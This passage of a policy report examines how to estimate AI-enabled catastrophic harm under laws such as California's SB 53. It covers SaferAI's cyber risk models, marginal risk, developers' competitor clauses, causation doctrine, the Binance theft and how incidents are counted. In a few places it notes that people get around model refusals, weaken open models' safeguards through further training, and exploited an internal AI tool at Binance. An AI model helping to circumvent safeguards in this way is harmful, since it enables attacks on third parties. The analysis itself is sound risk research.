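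Expected harm is the average result, which differs from the most common one. The highest 5% of the simulated late-2025 results alone add at least $87 million to the average, so the average is presumably well above $103 million. The uncertainty is also large, with the top of the late-2025 range almost 200 times the bottom.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues contrast this approach with a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to sort likelihood and severity into coarse bands. A band from $100 million to $1 billion is narrower than the range around a figure like $103 million, even though the single figure looks more precise.

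### Simulated experts and the other eight scenarios

SaferAI lacked the resources to repeat the human exercise for every scenario, so it used simulated experts for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each stage were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the gaps grew, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times as large.

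The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Estimates of a quantity can spread further than estimates of a probability, which can't exceed 100%. For example, one expert could expect 20 criminal groups and another 500 (invented figures). So the widest uncertainty is about how people would respond to better AI, which a test of hacking ability doesn't measure.

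The human answers are also an imperfect standard. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every capability level. The simulated experts disagreed less among themselves, but they were all one language model given five persona descriptions, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Murray and colleagues found that late-2025 AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage from email fraud by amateurs rose most, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal messages and research victims. The totals were higher still for AI that saturated the tests. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

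In the two exceptions, espionage by a leading state agency and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI reduced expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled teams or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues point to a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Suppose a factor's lowest value is 0, its most likely value is 10 and its highest is 100. The formula above gives an average of about 23. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but lowers the maximum to 40, the average falls to about 13, even though nobody has suggested that AI makes the typical attack less harmful. Narrower ranges could also have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

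### What the figures leave out

When the simulation multiplies the factors, it treats them as independent apart from their shared link to the test scores and to one expert's views. In reality, criminals notice what pays. If AI raises the damage that an attack can do, and with it the ransom, more groups will probably take it up. For two factors X and Y,

average of X × Y = (average of X × average of Y) + covariance of X and Y,

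where the covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together. Leaving out a positive covariance makes the total too low.

Other assumptions make the figure too high. One is that attackers get better AI but defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, which may be true for a year or two but is less convincing for a lasting increase in damage. They also assume that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, because people still find ways around safeguards. The risk models leave out the chance that attackers get unrestricted access, so a developer that wanted a figure for its own safeguarded model would have to multiply by that chance. It is hard to tell whether the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

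The tests also match some of the factors only loosely. Neither measures social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access, although some of the scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues tie the size of a ransom to Cybench, reasoning that a model that is good at cryptography puzzles might encrypt files more effectively, but they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either test.

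The estimates stop at the hardest tasks in the two tests, so every AI model that can do all of them gets the same damage figure, however much more it can do. This problem has grown since the papers came out. The late-2025 column is already well behind the strongest models, two of which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 2026. A pathway model therefore needs harder tests, with new expert estimates for them, about as often as AI models become able to do every task in the old ones.

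SaferAI has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents, apart from rough comparisons like the one with worldwide ransoms. This would be difficult because victims often keep attacks quiet, attackers rarely publish their failures, and records of which attacks used AI are too inconsistent to isolate its effect. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and consider them more useful for comparing scenarios and seeing where experts disagree. That advice seems right, although these comparisons also depend heavily on the simulated experts.

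### Yearly damage and the billion-dollar incident

Even if the ransomware figure were exactly right, it would give only the expected yearly damage, not the chance of a single incident above California's $1 billion threshold.

In one hypothetical scenario, criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year that cost $100,000 each. In another, there is a 1% chance each year of a single attack that costs $10 billion. Expected damage is $100 million a year in both, but the chance of an incident above $1 billion is zero in the first and 1% a year in the second.

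In general, let λ be the average number of successful attacks per year and q the share of them that cause more than some amount h. If attacks occur independently of one another, then

expected yearly damage = λ × average damage per attack,

and

P(at least one attack above h in a year) = 1 − e^(−λq),

which is close to λq when λq is small. The first formula needs only the average damage, while the second needs to know how often damage is extreme. The average doesn't reveal this, since very different mixes of small and large attacks can have the same average.

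The ransomware scenario resembles the first invented scenario. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year at roughly $0.8 million each. If AI made successful attacks ten times as frequent, yearly damage would pass $1 billion. No single attack would come near that amount, because the victims are companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million, so the scenario would not meet California's single-incident threshold. SaferAI's recovery costs also include staff time and lost business, which don't count toward California's property-damage figure.

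The percentiles in the table are easy to misread in the same way. They describe uncertainty about the yearly average, so the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means that, on the simulated experts' answers, there is a 5% chance that average yearly damage is above $1.75 billion. It does not mean that damage has a 5% chance of exceeding that amount in a given year. The methodology paper's example of a useful result, 90% confidence that "the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", also concerns a yearly average, although the dollar figure happens to match California's.

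Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up a large part of the average. They also note that experts find such losses hard to judge, and they think decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. Estimating that probability would require separate work on the extreme cases.

One of their scenarios, a state-backed attack on a large electricity company intended to cause billions of dollars in losses, is much closer to the statutory threshold. If nearly every successful attack cost more than $1 billion, the expected number of successes, N × A × P, would be close to the exceedance probability, as long as it was small. But this is one of the eight scenarios for which no humans estimated AI's effect. According to the simulated experts, late-2025 AI couldn't yet help much with the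 hardest part of such an attack, but AI able to saturate the tests probably could.

Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms also splits the risk into what attackers can do, what they are willing to do and how much damage results. It reports both the chance of a $10 billion attack and the expected damage from all such worms. The assumption about AI that roughly tripled respondents' median estimate of that chance raised median expected damage two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A regulator with a threshold for single incidents needs to know the chance of one large attack, while an insurer or a finance ministry might care more about expected damage.

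An analysis can also start from the size of the harm. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report by Matthew van der Merwe published in July 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage through the American power grid. It estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The report examines two ways of causing such a blackout and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The result is therefore harder to link to a test, because no one score would show that AI had removed the main obstacle. But the analysis, like the laws, concerns a single event of a stated size.

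### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic asked whether the long chain of estimates was worth building. The critic expected it would be more accurate to give experts a detailed description of a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year, mainly because experts can allow for how people will react. Attacks multiply when they become profitable, companies spend more on security when they lose money, the easiest targets run out, and governments may step in if losses get bad enough. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one stage of an attack.

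SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions are easier to reason about. They cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts produced better answers. They acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of risk model. They also argued that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it gives little guidance on which defences to improve or which tests to build.

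The critic was not persuaded by the point that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic argued that experts who agree about every part but disagree about the total must disagree with how the researchers combined the parts, and that the method hides this disagreement instead of resolving it. The researchers answered that people who give different totals may be picturing different scenarios, and that narrow questions ensure that everyone estimates the same thing.

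Both arguments have some merit, and they concern different sources of error. Narrow questions reduce misunderstandings between experts but don't help with anything the formula leaves out. The researchers agreed that treating the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed is probably their method's biggest drawback. The researchers could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link is, which may be harder than answering the original questions.

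Broad questions also have a poor record, as the implausibly high damage totals in Halstead and Righetti's survey showed. Experts who are free to consider every factor may still combine them badly. No study has compared the two approaches on AI-enabled cyberattacks. SaferAI would like to use both, checking its detailed estimates against direct ones, but has lacked the time and money.

The two sides did agree that two test scores are not enough evidence. The critic doubted that one could learn much from such scores about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, and the researchers said that relying on the two tests was probably the main limitation of the current approach. The researchers are working to add results from simulated networks, records of what AI models do during tests, and data on real incidents.

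### Extending the method to biology

SaferAI planned to release all nine cyber risk models in full and has begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. As far as is publicly known, it has not released a biological risk model with figures. It is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control of an AI system.

In principle, the formula also works for biology, with deaths or injuries in place of dollars, but the inputs would be much harder to estimate. SaferAI's ransomware baseline could draw on police figures, company surveys and court records, although these are incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that no comparable database of biological attacks exists, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that include people who can relate test scores to real-world help, biological weapons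 specialists who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners.

The closest published biological estimates are Righetti's. His reviewers' 90% range for expected deaths was proportionally wider than either of the AI ranges for ransomware damage.

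## How much of a harm counts as the model's contribution?

SaferAI's damage calculation starts from a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. Any estimate of a model's effect needs a comparison like this, because the laws are about harm that a model helps to cause, and people carried out attacks before they had AI. Lawyers and philosophers call the world without the model the counterfactual. After a release, researchers can count the attacks that happened, but they can't observe how many would have happened without the model.

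Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a catastrophic incident if a developer releases a model, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. The risk that the model adds is

p₁ − p₀.

SB 53 uses a slightly different test, which is whether the model will "materially contribute" to the casualties or damage. A model can contribute to an incident that would have happened without it. Suppose a group would have injured 40 people in a chemical attack on its own, but a model's advice raises the number to 60 (invented figures). The model added 20 casualties, well below California's threshold, but it arguably contributed to an incident with 60, which is above the threshold.

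The act has no rule for dividing a harm between a model and other causes. If material contribution is a yes-or-no condition, all 60 casualties count once the model meets it. If the model has to contribute to each person's injury, perhaps only the extra 20 count.

### One model, several baselines

The value of p₀ depends on what else people could use. Suppose 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task with a new model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

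| What novices would use otherwise | Success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1% | 9 percentage points |
| Today's books, websites and search, without AI | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| Everything available today, including rival models | 9% | 1 percentage point |

The same model multiplies the success rate by ten, by five or by 1.1, depending on the row.

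OpenAI uses the first row for biology. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline is fixed at a date before ChatGPT, so later progress by OpenAI and its rivals doesn't make the level harder to reach. The company also tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't cause the harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. A risk can therefore qualify even if the model only makes an old kind of attack much cheaper. The cybersecurity thresholds have no 2021 baseline and instead describe what the model can do.

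California's exclusion for public information is closer to the second row, because it counts only sources "other than a foundation model". Unlike OpenAI's baseline, California's includes a manual published in 2024 and arguably excludes GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020.

California's baseline can also change. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, a literal reading of the act makes that website a source other than a foundation model. The developer of a later chatbot could then cite that website to claim the exclusion. As AI-written text spreads, the exclusion could cover more of what models produce, and the act has no provision to prevent this.

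The exclusion applies to information, so it matters more for a model that gives advice than for one that breaks into a network by itself. Even with advice, people could disagree about whether information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". The facts that explain a failed experiment may all be in published papers, but a beginner would have to find the right papers and work out which facts apply. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, but a high score doesn't show whether the underlying information is accessible in the legal sense.

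The choice of baseline also determines which experiments are relevant. A trial whose control group has the internet but no AI comes fairly close to California's comparison. A trial that compares a new model with an older one is more relevant to the third row.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act copies California's exclusion and adds a second comparison, covering help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", with no mention of foundation models. A developer whose rivals already offer the same help to everyone couldn't use the exclusion, but it could argue that the help is publicly available. Taken literally, the phrase would even exempt help from the model under assessment if the public can use that model. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), has "not otherwise publicly available", which avoids that result and is presumably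 what the sponsors meant. That wording still leaves open whether help from a rival model counts as publicly available.

Companies can also mix baselines. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework adopts the "materially contribute" wording but mentions only fatalities, not serious injuries. Its lowest tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The next tier covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If public information has improved enough since then, one model could fit both descriptions.

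### The case for marginal risk

The comparison with everything else available became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argued that many warnings about open models showed only that a model could help with something harmful. The paper argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or a search engine.

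Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. An analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk that open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most didn't have the evidence to establish a marginal risk. They did judge, however, that open image generators had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

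The argument rests on the benefits that restrictions would take away. Open models help researchers, small companies and people who don't want to send their data to a large developer. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for the same money, blocking a release gives up those benefits and makes nobody safer. This is a good argument when attackers do have such an alternative, but somebody has to show that they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the reasoning, yet finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the alternatives, nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint.

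Under that framework, the amount of testing would depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them would get less. But an attacker can use a closed model's abilities only by getting past its safeguards, so an open model that lags behind on every benchmark could still add a lot of risk if it is the best model available without safeguards.

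The framework partly recognises this with the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. Its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if users could get around its refusals. People can also weaken an open model's protections by training it further. A comparison on the day of release therefore can't determine how much harm the model will eventually add.

### Risk that rises in small steps

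If developers compare each release only with the one before, total risk can become large without any single release appearing dangerous. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of its previous value. Each developer could fairly describe its own addition as small, but after 20 releases the chance would be about 6.7 times what it was at the start (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

A rule tied to the frontier has the same weakness. As the best closed models improve, a model can be more capable and still count as "well below" them, so the level of ability that gets light treatment keeps rising.

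Supporters of marginal risk can reply that the baseline doesn't have to be the latest release. A comparison with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021, measures the whole increase since then. But it doesn't show whether withholding this particular model would reduce the danger, and the comparison gets harder to make every year because, although researchers can block AI tools during an experiment, they can't easily find volunteers whose knowledge and habits are still those of 2021.

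Another reply is that if each model adds little, one company's restraint achieves little, and only a rule for all developers can limit the total. That seems right, but whoever makes the rule would still need an estimate of the total. The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes periodically could help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is supposed to be candid in them about a model's absolute risk, even where its marginal risk is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous. In the notation above, a reader would learn about p₁ as well as p₁ − p₀.

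### What companies do when a rival goes first

A rival's release of an equally capable model can't move OpenAI's own model out of the High level, because the biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. But the release can affect the safeguards that OpenAI's model needs. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' protections.

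The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

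The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's. But it would let OpenAI lower them most of the way to a careless rival's level. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this either, because OpenAI would measure the change in risk from a level that the rival's release had already raised.

Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar provision. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause development if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time.

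Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a personal post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

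Google DeepMind is less specific in its 2025 framework, and warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the most serious level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model that only matches one already on the market wouldn't reach that level.

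### When either of two models would have been enough

Suppose an attacker needs help that either model A or model B could provide. Removing only one of the models changes nothing, because the attacker can use the other. So p₁ − p₀ is zero for each developer, even though the attack would fail if neither model existed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Marginal risks calculated one model at a time can therefore add up to much less than the risk from all the models together.

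Courts faced this problem long before AI in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In a 1920 Minnesota case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a railway's fire merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. A strict but-for test could have cleared the railway, since the other fire might have done the same damage alone. The court let the jury hold the railway responsible if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it alone would have been enough to cause the harm at the same time.

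California juries usually consider whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. The British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956) is closer to SB 53's wording. A worker became ill after inhaling dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had materially contributed to the disease, and it treated any contribution that was more than negligible as material. If SB 53 used "materially" in the same sense, fairly modest help from a model would be enough. But the case doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned a disease that built up gradually rather than a single incident.

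More often, an attacker will use model A and not model B. Courts generally treat what actually produced a harm as its cause, and ignore what would have produced it otherwise. For example, a gunman who shoots somebody dead has killed them even if a second gunman was ready to do it. In a marginal-risk assessment made before release, however, A's contribution is zero because B is available. A developer could therefore be right to report that its model added no risk, and a court could still find later that the model was a cause of the harm.

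It is uncertain how much of this applies to SB 53, which is mainly about publishing and reporting, not compensation. The act doesn't define "materially contribute". Its exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", which repeats the undefined phrase. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the phrase without adding a test for it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, so courts may have few chances to interpret the phrase. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation.

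### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI has blamed North Korea. North Korea denies it. The size of the loss was public within days. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The remaining loss of roughly $3.45 billion is still more than three times the dollar figure in California's definition.

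Binance's incident report describes a five-month operation. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

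AI may have played a part at other points, but the evidence is thin. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the first engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool, so AI was involved in how the mistake came about but not as a tool the attackers used. The fake recruiters also shared a social media account with personal photographs and videos. Landymore suggests they might have made these with AI, but acknowledges that this is unclear from Binance's report.

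Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance after the theft that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as blaming AI for the breach, but the quotation is about hacking in general and doesn't mention anything AI did at Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon.

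Segal's and Zhao's statements could both be true. Attackers may use a model for a step that doesn't require one, because the model saves them time or improves their chances. Segal's remark is close to the but-for test, which doesn't count unnecessary help, though a test of material contribution could.

It is similarly hard to determine how much the internal tool contributed. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer when they used it, and they might have reached the other two developers by another route. The tool's marginal contribution to the loss could be close to zero if it only saved them a few days, or the entire $6.3 billion if they would have failed without it. An investigator would need to know what the tool did, what else the attackers had tried, and how likely they were to succeed without it. To apply California's definition, the investigator would also need to know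 whether a frontier model powered the tool and how closely people directed it.

Most of the tests that developers run before release would have missed this route, because they measure what a model can do for an attacker who has chosen to use it. At Binance, the attackers exploited an AI tool that the company had installed for its own staff. The damage such a tool can do depends heavily on which systems the customer connects it to, and the customer usually decides that after the model's release.

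## How are harms added up across incidents, users and models?

The thieves who took $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 emptied one company's wallets in one operation, so most people would count the theft as one incident. Other harms are harder to count. Suppose a chatbot's advice helps 20 strangers each carry out a chemical attack that seriously injures three people. The total of 60 injuries is above California's casualty threshold, but no single attack comes close to it, so the result depends on whether a regulator adds up injuries per model or per attack. It also depends on the period counted, since the 20 attacks might happen in one year or over ten.

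### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 settles part of this by counting only harm from a single incident. The chemical attacks would presumably be 20 incidents, none of them catastrophic. But the act doesn't define "incident" by itself. It defines a "critical safety incident" partly as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the definition of catastrophic risk itself depends on the phrase "a single incident".

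Fraud is a harder case. The act's list of conduct includes theft "by false pretense" if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal has a model run a fraud campaign unsupervised, and over six months it takes $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total. A prosecutor could argue that this is one incident, because one model followed one instruction. The developer could answer that the model deceived each victim separately, so there were 200,000 incidents of $6,000 each.

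The bill's history favours the developer. The July 2025 draft included the word "scheme", which surely covers a fraud campaign, but the enacted law dropped it. Courts often infer from such a deletion that legislators meant to narrow the law. The theft clause would still have a purpose under the narrow reading, because a single theft can exceed $1 billion, as the October 2026 theft from Binance did.

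Summaries of the act differ on this point. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, keeps both the single-incident requirement and the limit to property damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes catastrophic risks as outcomes that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion "in damages". The fraud campaign would count under that looser description.

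### One occurrence or two at the World Trade Center

Insurers have argued for much longer about how to count events, because many policies set a deductible and a maximum payment for each event. The largest dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Silverstein Properties, which had recently leased the World Trade Center, had about $3.5 billion of insurance "per occurrence". The loss far exceeded that, so the company could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attacks counted as one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

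The Congressional Research Service summarised both arguments. Silverstein pointed out that two airliners had hit two towers about 18 minutes apart, each starting a separate fire and causing a separate collapse. The insurers replied that two groups had carried out one plan, with one method and one purpose, in a short time.

The answer depended on the wording of each contract. Silverstein's broker had sent many of the insurers a form that defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause or … one series of similar causes", whatever the period or area. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the attacks were one occurrence under that definition. Where a contract didn't define the word, the court found it ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury. In *SR International Business Insurance v. World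 Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006), the same court upheld verdicts that treated the attacks as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others.

A later English case concerned reinsurance of claims against the airlines and the companies that ran their security checks. The arbitrators considered how far the losses shared a cause, a place, a time and a purpose. They decided that there had been two events because two planes were hijacked, even though both hijackings were part of one plot.

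| Wording | Who decided | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "One cause or … one series of similar causes" | U.S. appeals court, 2003 | One |
| Contracts of nine insurers not bound by that form | New York jury, 2004 | Two |
| Losses "arising out of one event" | London arbitrators, upheld in 2013 | Two |

In the World Trade Center insurance case, the parties agreed on what had happened and disputed only how many occurrences it amounted to. In *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, Pasich (2005) writes that the jury's verdict of two occurrences was worth up to $1.1 billion to Silverstein. Claims Journal (2006) put the total that the company could recover at about $4.6 billion.

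*September 11 WTC Attacks* (2013), by the law firm Clyde & Co, argues that the English arbitrators could legitimately have decided either way. Earlier English cases had established that a plan isn't an event, although carrying out a plan can be one. The fraud campaign raises the same difficulty. Its losses share a purpose and arguably a cause, but they happen over six months and in thousands of places.

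Courts can also split much smaller sequences of events into separate incidents. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a truck whose dump box hit an overpass and fell onto the road, where two vehicles struck it within about 25 minutes. The court, applying New York law, counted three accidents.

None of these rulings binds a court interpreting SB 53, since most of them depended on what the parties to a contract had agreed. But they show that an undefined word for an event can have more than one reasonable meaning. Silverstein's broker had chosen a broad definition so that the policyholder would pay only one deductible for a group of related losses, but it helped the insurers instead because the loss exceeded the limit for one occurrence. Under SB 53, however, a broad reading of "incident" can only bring more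 harm within the definition, so developers have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

### How cyber insurers define an event

Insurers also worry about accumulation, which happens when one cause leads to claims on many policies at once. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020) compares cyber risk with earthquakes. An insurer that covers buildings in Japan and California can be confident that no single earthquake will damage all of them. Computer systems have no such clear boundaries, because companies on different continents may run the same software.

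Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* (2024) defines a systemic event as "a cyber incident that impacts multiple entities in a single act". For example, Chubb counts an attack on a flaw in file-transfer software used by thousands of businesses as one event, however many of them lose money. Other insurers may define the term differently. When the ABI, the trade association for British insurers, published guidance with Lloyd's of London, an ABI director said that no single definition of a major cyber event exists and that there isn't yet enough historical evidence to build one. The guidance offers components from which each firm can build its own definition.

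Chubb also describes systemic events as harm to many customers through "shared elements or commonalities". A widely used AI model is a shared element. If a flaw in the model causes failures at a thousand companies on the same day, that fits both of Chubb's descriptions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly warns that reliance on a few frontier models could expose health care and finance to systemic failures. But if a thousand unrelated criminals use the same model to attack a thousand companies, the attacks share an element but are not a single act.

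Attacks on a handful of similar companies, one after another, fall between these two cases. Moody's warns that insurers' models don't adequately account for all such series of large losses from separately targeted attacks. An AI agent that attacks ten similar banks in a month could cause such a series, and SB 53 gives no guidance on whether to count the attacks as one incident or ten.

### NotPetya and the cost of one release

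The total harm from an incident depends heavily on what people include, as with NotPetya, a worm that Halstead and Righetti used in their forecasts. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 through tax software that most companies operating in Ukraine had installed. It spread through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies and shut down businesses around the world. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by three Federal Reserve economists, gives the usual damage estimate of $10 billion.

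*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the worm hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and Merck. None reported costs above $1 billion at the time, but together their costs were about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost more, an estimated $7.3 billion, because they couldn't get deliveries or supplies. The economists made this estimate by comparing the customers with similar firms that had no such links. An earlier version of the study put this loss at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020).

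| What the figure includes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, as reported for 2017 | $670 million |
| Merck, its own later estimate | $1.4 billion |
| Eight listed companies hit directly | About $1.8 billion |
| Insured losses by mid-2019 | More than $3 billion |
| Losses of the eight companies' customers | $7.3 billion |
| Economic loss worldwide | About $10 billion |

NotPetya caused well over $1 billion in damage if its release counts as one incident, but if each infected company counts as a separate incident, none of the eight companies had reached $1 billion on the first figures. Counting the release as one incident seems more natural, because the attackers released the worm once and it then spread on its own.

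Even then, California counts only property damage, which on an ordinary reading excludes business interruption such as lost sales and delayed deliveries. Wiped data is arguably damaged property, and the cost of restoring it is a reasonable measure of the damage. Crosignani and colleagues give separate restoration costs for two companies. The food company Mondelez spent $84 million of its $180 million on investigating and restoring its networks, and the software company Nuance spent $24 million of its $92 million on restoration. If the proportions were similar at the other six companies, restoration would have cost all eight roughly $0.7 billion. Other victims, including hospitals, government agencies and many Ukrainian firms, would add to that. Even so, the property damage from one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history might have been fairly close to California's dollar threshold,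 either above or below it.

Loss figures also keep changing. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published two years after the attack, put the cost to FedEx at about $1 billion, up from the $300 million the company first disclosed. Merck's later estimate of $1.4 billion, reported by Elgan (2024), is about twice its 2017 figure and includes lost production. Business groups objected to SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports because a company may not know all the facts by then, though the act allows amended reports. After an attack like NotPetya, a developer could easily reach day 15 without knowing whether the damage would pass $1 billion.

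### Why probabilities don't simply add

Developers face a similar problem when they combine estimates made before a release. Suppose an analyst gives one catastrophic scenario a 2% chance this year and another a 3% chance. For any two scenarios A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose one scenario has a 2% chance of happening and another has a 3% chance. If they can't happen together, the chance of at least one is 5%. If the first happens only as part of the second, the chance is 3%. For example, "a state steals the model" and "a state attacks a power grid with the model" may describe the same disaster, and an analyst who adds their probabilities would then count it twice.

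The sum is therefore an upper limit on the chance that at least one of the listed scenarios happens. The chance of crossing a harm threshold can be higher, because one incident can cause several kinds of damage that cross the threshold only when added together. For example, an incident that causes two kinds of damage worth $600 million each crosses a $1 billion threshold.

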